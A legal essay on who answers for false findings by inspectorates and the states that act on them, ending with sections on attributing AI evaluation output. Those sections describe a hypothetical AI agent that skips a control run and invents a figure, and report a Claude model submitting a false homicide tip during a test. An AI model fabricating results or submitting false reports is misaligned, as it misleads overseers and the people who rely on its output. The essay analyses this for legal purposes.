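Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, made the best-known accusation that the IAEA committed an error of law. In August 2012 the Director General reported that the Agency could verify the non-diversion of Iran's declared nuclear material, but could not give credible assurance about *undeclared* material or conclude that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. In his reply, *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (Arms Control Law, 2012), Joyner argued that only the non-diversion of declared material was a lawful test, and that Iran met it and so was in full compliance with its safeguards agreement.

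Joyner argued that the Security Council's resolution 1737 of 2006 did not widen the Agency's powers. The resolution called on Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors broader access. He read "calls on" as an invitation, and in his view even an order to ratify would have bound Iran without giving the Agency new powers. He conceded that Iran was breaching the resolution in other ways, for example by continuing to enrich uranium.

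The Agency relied on a footnote, which cited the record of a Board meeting on 30 March 1995 for the claim that the Board had confirmed many times since 1992 that safeguards agreements cover undeclared activities. The record was poor evidence for that claim. Joyner looked it up and found that the cited paragraph was a summing-up the chairman had read aloud. The passages Joyner quoted show no vote, and the Philippines, Brazil and China all criticized the text or the way the chairman had produced it. Brazil also welcomed the Director General's earlier assurance that accepting the proposals would not endorse the Secretariat's legal interpretations.

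The argument then moved to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where two specialists opposed Joyner. Joyner (2012) argued that the Additional Protocol would have had no reason to exist if the safeguards agreement already covered undeclared material. In *“All” materials means all materials*, Christopher Ford (2012), a former US official, relied on article 2 of Iran's agreement, which gives the Agency the right and the obligation to ensure safeguards on "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. He added that, on Joyner's reading, Iran could escape any duty to safeguard its enrichment programme by removing it from its declaration.

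Joyner (2012) answered that Ford had left out the phrase "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", which limits the Agency to the agreed procedures. He said those procedures amount to a declaration by the state and a check that it is correct. Persbo (2012) pointed out that they also include special inspections, under which the Agency can ask for very wide access. The Agency would hardly need these inspections if it had to verify only declared material.

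The fullest reply came from Rockwood, a lawyer who had worked on safeguards at the IAEA for 28 years. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, she reported that the drafters of INFCIRC/153 had considered and rejected a proposal to limit inspection to the material that the state reported. She also cited better precedents than the footnote did. In September 1991 the Board asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was both correct and complete, and in February 1993 it adopted a resolution requiring the same of North Korea's initial report. On her account, the Additional Protocol still had a purpose, because it gave the Agency better tools for a task that the safeguards agreement had already assigned to it.

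The critics have the stronger case on the text and its history. Joyner's best remaining objection is to the Agency's reliance on Board decisions as authority, which he questioned in Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013). The Agency is one of the two parties to the safeguards agreement, and a party to a contract cannot normally settle its meaning by a vote of its own directors. The DIPublico essay goes further and argues that the Board may find non-compliance, but only a court or tribunal could authoritatively determine a breach of the treaty. No court or tribunal has made such a determination.

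If one did, and agreed with Joyner, findings based on undeclared material would rest on an error of law, which the Agency's sincerity would not excuse. The honest-error defence is weakest against this kind of claim, though an accused state would still have to connect the error to a specific duty and to its losses.

### Due diligence and good faith

Most of an inspectorate's duties require a certain kind of conduct, not a result. They resemble the duty normally owed by a surgeon, who may have done everything required even if the patient dies. The Agency must take "every precaution" to protect secrets, for example, and must keep inconvenience to a minimum. Its duty not to pass safeguards information to outsiders is closer to a carrier's contractual duty to deliver a crate, which requires a result, because a leak breaches it however careful the Agency was.

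If accuracy is a duty at all, it is surely one of conduct. Such a duty is usually called due diligence, meaning the care that one can reasonably expect in the circumstances. The ICJ applied this standard to states in the Bosnian case of 2007, holding that the duty to prevent genocide requires them to use all means reasonably available, not to succeed. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added that the standard rises with the risk of the activity and changes with scientific knowledge. An accusation that could lead to sanctions seems to demand a lot of care.

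But due diligence describes how well one must perform a duty, and the duty itself needs a separate legal source. Klabbers discusses this problem in the case of Haiti, where UN peacekeepers brought cholera in 2010. A charge of negligence presupposes an obligation not to be negligent, and he thought the victims' best hope was that a court would find one among the general principles of law. Even then, the UN would escape responsibility if it could show that it had taken reasonable precautions. The peacekeepers had apparently tested negative before they left and may have caught the disease afterwards. The UN Secretary-General apologized to Haitians in December 2016 but did not accept legal responsibility.

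An accused state starts from a somewhat better position than the Haitians because it has a treaty with the Agency, which both parties must perform in good faith. Good faith rules out inventing evidence, hiding a test result that clears the state, or reporting a breach as a favour to a powerful member, but it does not rule out mistakes. In a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the ICJ said that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". A state could still argue that performing paragraph 7 in good faith means measuring with reasonable care. This is a modest reading of the text and probably the most convincing way to fill the gap.

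On that reading, the Agency could lose the gloves case. A good manual would not be a complete defence, because the inspector's carelessness counts as the Agency's own. The Agency would have a stronger defence if the inspector had followed every instruction and the particles had come from a sealed pack of swabs that the manufacturer had contaminated. Even then, a tribunal might ask whether anyone had tested a clean swab from the same pack. The state would have trouble proving any of this, since the laboratory records belong to the Agency.

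### Would the fear of claims make inspectors timid?

Defenders of the present position also argue from policy. Only the accused state is likely to sue, and nobody can easily sue over a diversion that inspectors missed, so the risk of claims would only encourage milder reports. In the plant with the imprecise scales, it would raise the threshold from 3.3 kg towards 4.7 kg, and more real thefts would go unnoticed. Before 1991, when inspectors looked mainly at declared material, the IAEA missed Iraq's secret programme. Since the Agency is obliged as well as entitled to apply safeguards to all material, staying silent to avoid a claim could itself breach the agreement.

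English judges have argued over the same fear. In 1988 the House of Lords refused to let the mother of a murder victim sue the police for a negligent investigation, partly because liability might make officers defensive. In 1994 it allowed a man to sue over a carelessly written employment reference, although the defendants warned that employers would stop writing frank ones. The reference case is closer to that of a false finding, because the harm came from a damaging report that others relied on. Neither decision was based on much evidence about how people behave when they might be sued. Inspectors would not pay awards themselves, so liability may affect them less than people who make this argument assume.

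The opposing argument is that an inspectorate that never answers for its mistakes loses the trust it needs to gain access to sites. Iran International reported that Iran denounced the Board's June 2025 resolution as political and said no Agency report had mentioned non-compliance or diversion. The complaint proves little about the Agency's staff, since the Board, not the Secretariat, decides whether to use the term "non-compliance". RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* makes this distinction but grants that the charge of politicization may have some substance against the Board. The Board's supporters also appeal to trust. In June 2026, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* defended the non-compliance finding as necessary to protect the credibility of safeguards.

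Both sides raise real concerns, but holding organizations liable for every error would be a bad way to reconcile them. A duty to use reasonable care and correct mistakes promptly would deter honest reporting much less.

### What Iran and Azerbaijan received

In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant and later at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran had declared no such material. It said the particles had come in on centrifuge parts bought abroad. This explanation sounded self-serving, particularly because Iran had earlier described its centrifuge programme as its own work. Iran had also refused for months to let inspectors take swabs at Kalaye, and had substantially altered the building before it agreed. Many people outside the Agency took the particles as a sign of secret enrichment for weapons.

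In May 2005 Pakistan, where the parts had originated, sent centrifuge components to Vienna for comparison. In September the Director General reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of the foreign origin of most of the highly enriched particles. The Agency could not yet explain all the contamination, especially the particles of low-enriched uranium.

Iran received only that cautious statement in a report, with no apology or compensation. The Agency had never formally concluded that Iran made the material, so the Board had no finding to withdraw. Three weeks later the Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared imports and experiments that Iran had admitted. Iran could hardly have shown that the particles caused its later losses, and its own concealment had made the wrong explanation plausible. A state with a clean record would have deserved more sympathy,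 but its legal case would not obviously have been stronger.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies each year by how easy their rules made it to run a company. It was not a verification finding, but governments cared intensely about it. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, personally apologized to Chile for rankings that he thought had given a misleading impression of the country. Days later he wrote that there had been no sign of manipulation. He left the post that month.

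In August 2020 the Bank paused the report because of irregularities in its data. That December it published corrections to two editions. China's place in the 2018 edition fell from 78th to 85th, and Azerbaijan's in the 2020 edition rose from 34th to 28th. A law firm that the Bank hired concluded in September 2021 that pressure from senior leaders had led staff to improve China's score. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the firm's account of her role.

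If the law firm was right about China, the error was not honest, and a defence based on good faith would fail. But China had gained from the error. The country with a grievance was Azerbaijan, and it had no treaty in which the Bank promised to rank it correctly. The Bank announced no compensation. It restored Azerbaijan's six places fourteen months after publishing the ranking, and abolished the report nine months after that.

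## The view that states which act on a finding bear the responsibility

Most of the damage that follows a false finding comes from actions that governments take and an inspectorate cannot, such as closing a port, freezing a bank account or bombing a reactor. If the organization's best defence to a claim over sanctions is that someone else chose to impose them, the accused state may do better to pursue whoever did.

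There are good reasons for this view. Each state is legally responsible for its own conduct, and a trade ban is the act of the state whose customs officers enforce it, even if another body supplied the reason. A government can usually afford to pay compensation. It may have its own intelligence service, and it can wait for a second laboratory's results before it acts. If it could pass the whole risk of error to an inspectorate with no money, it would have little reason to wait for those results.

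### Countermeasures at the state's own risk

Under article 49 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may take countermeasures only against a state that "is responsible for an internationally wrongful act", and only to make it comply. The accused state must therefore actually have committed a breach. The commentary to the article, which *Countermeasures* reprints with later decisions, calls this an objective standard. A state that relies on its own assessment acts "at its own risk" and may be responsible if the assessment is wrong.

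Suppose a treaty requires state A to give state B's airline landing rights. The IAEA's Board finds B in non-compliance, and A suspends the landing rights until B accounts for its uranium. Two years later, a laboratory traces the particles that led to the finding to contaminated swabs. B had committed no breach, so A had no right to take countermeasures and was violating the aviation treaty from the first day. A owes B reparation for the lost flights even if its officials acted honestly.

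In a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France, the tribunal did not decide that a state could rely on an unjustified belief that another state had committed a breach. According to the commentary, it found that France had actually committed one. The tribunal's remark that each state establishes its own legal situation for itself therefore helps A less than it first seems to.

In 2008 another tribunal applied the rule strictly. Mexico had taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, and an American company, Corn Products International, brought a claim against it under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Mexico defended the tax as a countermeasure against earlier American breaches. The tribunal treated a prior breach as an absolute precondition, but it had no power to decide whether one had occurred because the United States was not a party to the case,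 and Mexico's defence failed. A state that relied on a finding would also have to prove the accused state's breach, possibly before a tribunal with no power to rule on it.

The tribunal also held that NAFTA gave investors rights of their own, which a countermeasure against their government could not remove. A company from the accused state that has similar treaty rights could therefore bring a claim even if its government were guilty. Under the commentary, companies without such rights may lose business or go bankrupt as a side effect of a lawful countermeasure, and they have no claim.

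The closest analysis of an honest mistake is *Scenario 21*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-linked cyber-defence research centre in Tallinn. In it, one state attacks another's power grid and plants evidence that incriminates a third state. The victim's intelligence service confirms the false attribution, and the victim shuts down the third state's grid in return. The victim is responsible for that shutdown even though the attacker deceived it. The 2001 articles do not include mistake of fact among the circumstances that excuse a breach, and on CCDCOE's reading none of the listed excuses depends on what the state believed.

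*Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* (Hernández Páez, 2024) describes the law of state responsibility as apparently silent on the consequences of such errors. Because the 2001 articles contain a list of excuses, the more natural reading is that an excuse missing from the list does not exist, though the silence could also mean that the matter is undecided.

### Whether an official finding excuses the mistake

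No court appears to have ruled on a state that took countermeasures because of an inspectorate's false finding. A's lawyers would say that the commentary is about a state's unilateral assessment, whereas A waited for a body that B had agreed to let in. They could add that the law ought to reward waiting. If A runs the same risk whether it relies on the IAEA or on an unconfirmed report from its own intelligence service, it gains no legal benefit by waiting for the IAEA.

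That is a decent argument for changing the rule, but it does not fit the current one. Article 49 allows the countermeasure only if B committed a breach, and a Board vote is merely evidence of a breach. B did not agree to bear losses from the inspectors' mistakes when it agreed to inspection. A's reliance on the finding would help show that it acted in good faith, but good faith does not reduce the compensation due for a breach. A could try to recover the money from the organization afterwards, but it would have to show which obligation the organization had broken.

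A treaty can free the acting state from responsibility by making the finding itself the condition for action. Suppose A supplies B with reactor fuel under an agreement that lets A stop deliveries once the Board finds non-compliance. If A stops, it is exercising a treaty right and owes B nothing, even if the finding is false. States that want to rely on findings safely could write such clauses, though an exporter's customers might not agree to them.

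A may also have had no right to take countermeasures even if the finding was true. The 2001 articles cover countermeasures by an injured state but leave open whether other states may take them, because practice was "embryonic", according to the commentary. B's safeguards agreement is with the IAEA, so a distant state would have to show that B had also broken an obligation owed to that state, for instance under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the breach had injured it.

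Military action is a simpler matter, because article 50 rules out force as a countermeasure. An attacker needs a right of self-defence or the Security Council's authorization, and a finding about uranium provides neither. The ICJ's 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective". A state bombed after a false finding would therefore have its strongest claim against the attacker, and would not have to prove that the finding was false.

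### Sanctions that break no rule

The rule about acting at one's own risk matters only if the measure would otherwise be unlawful, and many sanctions are lawful anyway. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. Examples in *Countermeasures* include embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. No general rule obliges one state to trade with another. If state A stops buying state B's oil and no treaty forbids it, A owes B nothing, even if it was careless in believing the finding.

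This is the most serious weakness in the case against states. Trade treaties reduce it somewhat, since members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not normally ban each other's goods. But WTO rules make an exception for essential security interests, and a panel that reviewed Russia's use of it in 2019 left governments considerable room to decide what those interests are. An accused state would have to identify the promise that each sanction broke.

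### When the Security Council has ordered the measures

If the Security Council orders every UN member to stop flights from B, A has a duty under the aviation treaty to admit them and a duty under the UN Charter to turn them away. Article 103 of the Charter gives the second duty priority. The International Law Commission, citing the ICJ's 1992 orders in the Lockerbie cases, noted that this priority extends to the Council's binding decisions. B therefore cannot hold A responsible for breaking the aviation treaty, even if the finding is later discovered to be false, because A was obeying the Council and not relying on its own view of the facts.

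The protection covers only what the Council ordered. The Council never banned Iran's oil exports, for example. The European Union (EU) imposed its own embargo on Iranian oil in 2012, and governments need their own legal justification for measures of that kind.

An order can also remain in force after the mistake behind it is discovered. Unless the resolution has an expiry date, states must keep enforcing the sanctions until the Council votes to end them, and any of the five permanent members can veto that decision. Until then, a government that knows B is innocent would still have to turn B's aircraft away.

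People and companies have a separate route in Europe, under human rights law. In 1993 Ireland impounded an aircraft that a Turkish company, Bosphorus, had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2005 that the impounding fell within Ireland's jurisdiction even though a European Community regulation implementing UN sanctions had required it. The court found no violation, because the Community protected the company's rights to a standard equivalent to that of the European Convention on Human Rights. In a Dutch case of 2009 it repeated that a state is responsible for its organs' acts even when another international obligation required them. In 2016 it found against Switzerland, whose courts had refused to examine whether the Council had acted arbitrarily in listing an Iraqi businessman for confiscation of assets. B's government could not use these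 rulings to recover its own losses, but a company affected by the sanctions might have its case heard.

### When a state answers for the organization's act

Sanctions aside, the accused state may want to pursue the governments that brought the finding about. Articles 58 to 62 of the 2011 articles set out when a state is responsible in connection with an organization's act:

- Article 58, aid or assistance: the state knowingly helps the organization to commit a wrongful act, and the act would also be wrongful if the state committed it.
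- Article 59, direction and control: the state directs and controls the organization in committing the act, under the same two conditions.
- Article 60, coercion: the state knowingly forces the organization into an act that would be wrongful for the organization if nobody had forced it.
- Article 61, circumvention: a member causes the organization to do something that would breach the member's own obligation if the member did it.
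- Article 62, acceptance or reliance: a member has accepted responsibility towards the injured party, or has led that party to rely on its responsibility.

Only member states can be responsible under articles 61 and 62, whereas articles 58 to 60 also apply to non-members. Under article 63, a state's responsibility does not relieve the organization of its own.

#### A state that votes for the finding

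A government that merely votes for a false finding is almost certainly not responsible for it. Under articles 58 and 59, an act that a member performs in accordance with the organization's rules does not "as such" make it responsible, and the rules provide for Board members to vote. The International Law Commission acknowledged that there would be borderline cases and thought that the size of the membership and the nature of the state's involvement would probably decide them. Casting one of 22 votes is far from borderline, but a government that drafted the resolution, lobbied for it and cut short the accused state's time to reply is closer to being a borderline case.

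Even that government could escape responsibility, because the act must also be wrongful if the government itself had committed it. The Agency's duties towards B come mainly from B's safeguards agreement. The governments on the Board are not normally parties to that agreement, so the one that pushed for an early vote never promised B a reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

A government may have made B a separate promise, however, and the Commission stressed that states remain bound by their own obligations when they act inside an organization. In 1995 Greece agreed not to object if what is now North Macedonia joined international organizations under a provisional name. In 2011 the ICJ held that Greece had broken that promise by objecting to the country's admission to NATO, although NATO itself decided not to invite the country. The Court declared the breach and ordered no compensation.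 By analogy, a government that had promised B not to support sanctions could breach that promise by voting for them, whether or not the finding was true.

#### A state that supplies false intelligence

In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The Agency found that they were forged, and ElBaradei told the Security Council so on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq. If the inspectors had missed the forgery, the documents could have led to a false finding.

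A government that passes on such documents in good faith is not responsible under article 58, because it lacks the required knowledge. The drafters had seen proposals for a lower threshold. In comments that the United Nations compiled in 2001 on the equivalent article for states, the Netherlands proposed covering a state that "knows or should have known" the circumstances, and the Nordic countries wanted to drop the knowledge requirement. Britain and the United States wanted a narrow reading. Both the 2001 and the 2011 texts require actual knowledge, so carelessness by an intelligence service is not enough to make its state responsible under this article.

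One might expect the rules to catch a deliberate liar at least. But the better the lie, the more likely it is that the inspectorate was honest and careful and committed no wrongful act at all, in which case the liar assisted nothing unlawful. CCDCOE reached a similar result for the state that framed its rival. That state had not assisted, controlled or coerced the victim into retaliating, and deceiving another government is not in itself a breach of international law. (If a state lends the inspectorate an AI system, one must first decide whose act the output is.)

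Coercion fits better on paper, since article 60 does not require the act to be wrongful for the coercing state. But under the commentary on the equivalent rule for states, coercion must leave the coerced state no effective choice. The United States pays roughly a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and a threat to withhold that money would frighten any Director General, but the Agency could still refuse to report a finding it did not believe.

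Circumvention may be the best basis for a claim against a state that lied to the organization, because article 61 applies even if the organization did nothing unlawful. Suppose state A has promised by treaty not to obstruct state B's civilian reactor, and then gives the Agency forged documents so that the Board cuts off its assistance to the reactor. A has used the Agency to do what it had promised not to do itself. B must prove that A intended this, since the International Law Commission excluded unintended results. B must also have had such a treaty with A, and these treaties are rare between states that forge evidence against each other.

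### The Tin Council and its creditors

The leading cases on whether members must pay an organization's debts concern the International Tin Council, an organization of 23 states and the European Economic Community that supported the price of tin by buying surplus metal. In October 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal brokers in London several hundred million pounds, and the creditors sued the members.

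The creditors lost in the Court of Appeal in April 1988 and in the House of Lords in October 1989. The Tin Council had made the contracts in its own name, and the judges treated it as a legal person separate from its members. The creditors also argued that international law made the members jointly liable unless the founding treaty clearly excluded this, but Lord Templeman found "no plausible evidence" of such a rule. The members nevertheless paid £182.5 million in 1990 to settle the litigation, because of political and commercial pressure.

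The cases concerned commercial contracts under English law, and the International Law Commission acknowledged that the judges had dealt with international law only incidentally. The cases are therefore good evidence of how a national court would treat a claim against IAEA members, but weaker evidence of what international law requires. However, the Institute of International Law, a private body of leading specialists, took the same general position in 1995, and Germany had argued for it in several international courts.

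Article 62 makes exceptions for members that accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led it to rely on their responsibility. Some treaties do make members pay, but a promise among themselves to fund the organization does not count as acceptance. The example of reliance is an arbitration that the British helicopter maker Westland brought after a joint arms venture of four Arab states collapsed. The arbitrators found in 1991 that the members' constant support had encouraged outsiders to trust the organization to meet its commitments. An accused state could hardly say the same of the IAEA, which has more than 170 members and has never suggested that they would answer for its findings. Even where article 62 applies, members are presumed to pay only what the organization does not.

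### What the United States paid for the *Yinhe*

In the summer of 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for poison gas to Iran. The accusation came from American intelligence. No inspectorate was involved, since the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force and the OPCW did not exist. American officials sounded certain. *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) quotes one who said "we know" the chemicals were bound for Iranian weapons plants and put the quantity at tens of tons.

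John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled in van Heijst's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018), an edited oral history, that his colleagues had thought the intelligence "solid gold". Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest, which seemed to confirm the intelligence but showed only that the container was aboard. Nobody could open it because the containers stood too close together.

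American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe* for nearly a month. China denied the charge but eventually agreed to an inspection led by Saudi officials in the port of Dammam. According to Tkacik, the container held toys, ballpoint pens and similar goods. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that the State Department acknowledged on 4 September that a search of the ship's 600 or so containers had found neither of the two chemicals.

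The department's spokesman, Mike McCurry, called the inconvenience to the ship and to the Chinese and Saudi governments "unfortunate" but said the information had come from credible sources. Some officials privately insisted that the chemicals had been aboard and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them. China demanded a public apology and $13 million (Los Angeles Times, *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*), but the United States refused both (South China Morning Post, *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light*).

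The harm to the United States was to its reputation. China was under sanctions over separate American claims that it had sold missile parts to Pakistan, and it used the affair to attack those claims. James Lilley, a former ambassador to Beijing, said in the Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* that the Americans had looked like "a bunch of Keystone Kops". Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, worried that the embarrassment would make everyone too cautious. Defenders of inspectorates fear that legal claims would have the same effect, but in this case the worry arose without any legal claim succeeding.

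China's claim would also have been difficult in law, because following a ship on the high seas is not unlawful in itself and the search took place with China's consent. Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, lost a case over the tanker *Heroic Idun*, which it had detained in 2022 after Nigerian authorities sent it WhatsApp messages and a diplomatic note about a suspected attempt to load oil without approval. *Landmark Defense of Freedom of Navigation* (Gunn and Cyrson, 2026) reports that a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled unanimously against Equatorial Guinea on 27 May 2026. Maritime Professional's *ITLOS Ruling* gives the main sums as about €2 million for an illegal fine and more than $12 million in further damages, including almost $4.2 million for the 26 crew members.

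The two law-firm accounts present the judgment as a defence of freedom of navigation, so it is not a ruling on mistaken reliance. The detention might have been unlawful even if Nigeria's suspicion had been correct. But Equatorial Guinea still had to pay, even though the suspicion came from another government. It had seized a ship and collected a fine, and a tribunal had jurisdiction over the case. The United States neither seized the *Yinhe* nor collected a fine, and it had withdrawn its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

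## Whose act the output of an AI evaluation is

American analysts and officials backed the accusation against the *Yinhe*, so nobody had to ask whose it was. An AI evaluation can produce an accusation that no person wrote and possibly no person read. Suppose a treaty bans AI models that are too good at designing pathogens. An inspectorate tests each declared model using AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents give the model 500 problems and score its answers. One agent skips a control run that would have exposed a fault in the scoring, and invents the missing figure. The fault goes undetected, and an innocent state's model scores above the limit.

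Attribution was easy with human inspectors, but attributing the output of an AI evaluation depends on whether the law treats the program as an actor or as a tool.

### Can software be an agent in law?

Programmers and lawyers mean different things by "agent". Lawyers go by the exact wording of article 2(d) of the 2011 articles, which covers a "person or entity" that an organization has charged with "carrying out, or helping to carry out, one of its functions" and through whom the organization acts. If software fits that definition, its output is the organization's act, just as an inspector's report is.

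The case for including software rests on the words "entity" and "helping". A program that sets 500 problems and scores the answers is helping to verify. The International Law Commission also drew on a 1989 opinion about the immunities of people on UN missions, in which the ICJ considered the nature of their mission rather than their administrative position. By that standard, a program's lack of a contract or job title would not matter.

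The wording and history of the definition count against this reading. The phrase is "through whom", and the Court wrote "any person" in 1949. The Commission extended the term to persons or groups of persons who act on an organization's instructions or under its control, and by "entities" it presumably meant bodies made up of people, such as companies. An IAEA inspector's scales also help to verify, but no one has called them an agent of the IAEA.

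On the ordinary reading, then, software is not an agent. This does not mean that nobody acted.

### Tracing the output to people

The most developed version of this answer is in Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, which starts from the principle that a state acts only through what human beings do or fail to do. If no human conduct contributed to the harm, the state is not responsible. The AI system is in effect an instrument, and the legal task is to identify the people who used it.

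An operator who supervises a very fast system, with no real capacity to influence the result, may have done nothing that counts as conduct. Boutin also describes automation bias, the tendency of people to approve a machine's recommendation because they are in no position to assess it. The decisions to develop, buy or deploy the system increasingly matter more than the operator's. If an army deploys a system without checking that it is reliable, that decision can be the basis for attributing the harm to the state.

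Boutin adds that a state can be responsible before anyone uses an AI system, if it fails to ensure during development and procurement that the system complies with the state's international obligations.

Most of this carries over to an inspectorate. In the pathogen example, its staff chose the AI agents, wrote their instructions and decided how much of the work to check, and those choices are the organization's conduct. The argument about procurement is harder to transfer, because a badly designed weapon can violate the laws of war but an inspectorate has no general duty to be accurate. A state accused by the IAEA could argue that the Agency's duty to make independent measurements requires it to test software before relying on it. The drafters of an AI treaty could write such a duty into the treaty.

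Some lawyers think there is no need to look for human conduct, since whatever a state's armed forces do officially is the state's act, with or without AI. They are right about an inspectorate in the ordinary case. If a section head signs the evaluation report and the governing body votes on it, the signature and the vote are human acts, even if the section head had only ten minutes to read 400 pages. The short reading time is relevant to whether the organization took enough care, but it does not change whose act the report was.

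### Treating the system as an agent

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that human decisions are enough under current law. She imagines an automated gun that guards a military base and mistakes fleeing villagers with machetes for attackers. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm the threat, and the commander approves the shooting. She considers it defensible to say that this honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the rule against attacking civilians. In the other version, a fully autonomous gun fires without human approval. The state is then responsible, because deploying such a weapon was itself wrongful and the commander is an organ of the state.

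Boutin makes attribution depend on a causal link between human conduct and the breach, whereas Pacholska requires no proof of causation once the commander's own decision was wrongful.

She was uneasy about relying on the commander, though. If the weapon had passed its legal review and then failed in conditions like those of its tests, it would seem unfair to try the commander in a military court so that the state could be responsible. She therefore proposed treating a fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state, so that the state would be responsible for the weapon much as it is for a soldier. The weapon would have no rights or duties of its own. She presented this as a possible change in the law, and noted that international law has no general rules on a state's responsibility for its objects, only special ones such as those for space objects.

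Pacholska took the idea further in a chapter on organizations, *Many hands in the black box* (2024). According to a summary by the Asser Institute (2023), the research centre in The Hague where she worked, she reads "agent" in the 2011 articles to include equipment that an organization owns. The "many hands" are the people in an organization who buy, adjust and run an AI system, and there may be so many that an injured party never learns who made the mistake. If the system is an agent, the injured party does not have to find out, and the organization cannot escape responsibility by giving the work to a machine.

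### When nobody approved the output

Both approaches lead to the same result for a report that people signed, but to different results when a system sends out its conclusions without review. Suppose the inspectorate has connected the pathogen evaluation to a service that alerts every member government as soon as a score passes the limit, and the service sends a false alert.

Under Boutin's approach, the relevant conduct is the decision to connect the system to the alert service. If the staff had tested the system thoroughly and had no reason to expect an invented control run, they acted reasonably, and an organization that owed only a duty of care would not have breached it. Under Pacholska's approach, the AI agent's conduct is the organization's conduct, and inventing a figure is an obvious failure of care. Instructions forbidding invention would not excuse the organization, just as a good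 manual does not excuse it when an inspector reuses gloves.

The choice between the two approaches therefore matters most when the machine made a gross error and the people working with it made none. It matters much less where a treaty requires a particular result. If the organization had promised not to reveal a developer's trade secrets and the alert disclosed them, the organization would be in breach under either approach, however careful its staff had been.

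The organization might still plead force majeure. Article 23 excuses a breach due to an irresistible force or unforeseen event that is beyond the organization's control and makes performance materially impossible. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a weapon's simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, unlike a failure in its design. The plea would be weak if an inspectorate knew that its AI agents sometimes invent figures, because article 23 does not apply when the organization has assumed the risk.

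An AI model submitted a false report of this kind about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026. Anthropic, an American AI developer, was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about the murder and had a form for tips, which the model filled in. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. The tip named nobody, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that it was marked as spam in the site's records and never went to the police.

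Anthropic treated the incident as its own. It notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that company representatives also met police officials. On 9 October the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and other incidents and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The company also began changing its training and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information.

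Both sides therefore treated the company, not the model, as responsible. Anthropic took responsibility by disclosing the mistake and trying to fix its cause, which is different from admitting legal liability. No detective had acted on the tip, so there was hardly any loss to compensate.

The incident suits Boutin's approach because it involved a human omission. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's explanation that they "did not rule out form submissions". If the instructions had ruled out form submissions and the model had submitted the form anyway, a human mistake would have been harder to identify, and Pacholska's approach would have been more useful. Anthropic was also the model's developer as well as its user, so there was no supplier to blame. The tip had to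 get past a spam filter, whereas an official alert from an inspectorate would go straight to governments.

### Systems that the inspectorate rents

Most inspectorates will probably pay a developer for access to an AI model that runs on the developer's computers, rather than own one. If only equipment the organization owns can be an agent, an inspectorate could avoid responsibility by renting a model, which is the kind of outsourcing Pacholska wanted to prevent. Her idea would work better without the ownership requirement, since Article 2(d) defines agents, including human inspectors, by the function the organization gave them.

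Ownership of the model makes no difference under Boutin's approach, because the organization itself decides to rent the model and rely on it. Renting does create new ways to be careless. The developer might replace the model with a newer version between two evaluations, so that the results come from different systems. An inspectorate that had not insisted on a fixed version would have made a procurement mistake, which the accused state could cite even if nobody could explain the score.

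The developer might also be an agent, since a company is an entity. If the inspectorate hires a company to design, run and score the whole evaluation, that company is helping to carry out verification, and its mistakes are attributable to the organization. A company that sells the same model to any paying customer has not been given a function by the inspectorate, just as an electricity supplier has not. Many contracts will fall between these two cases, for example when the developer's engineers adapt a general model to the inspectorate's tests. The result would then depend on the task the inspectorate gave the engineers and how closely it directed their work.

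### A system and staff on loan from a member state

A member state may lend an organization an evaluation system and the engineers who run it. Unless the state fully seconds the engineers, they still act partly for it, and article 7 applies. Under that article, their conduct is the organization's act if the organization "exercises effective control over that conduct".

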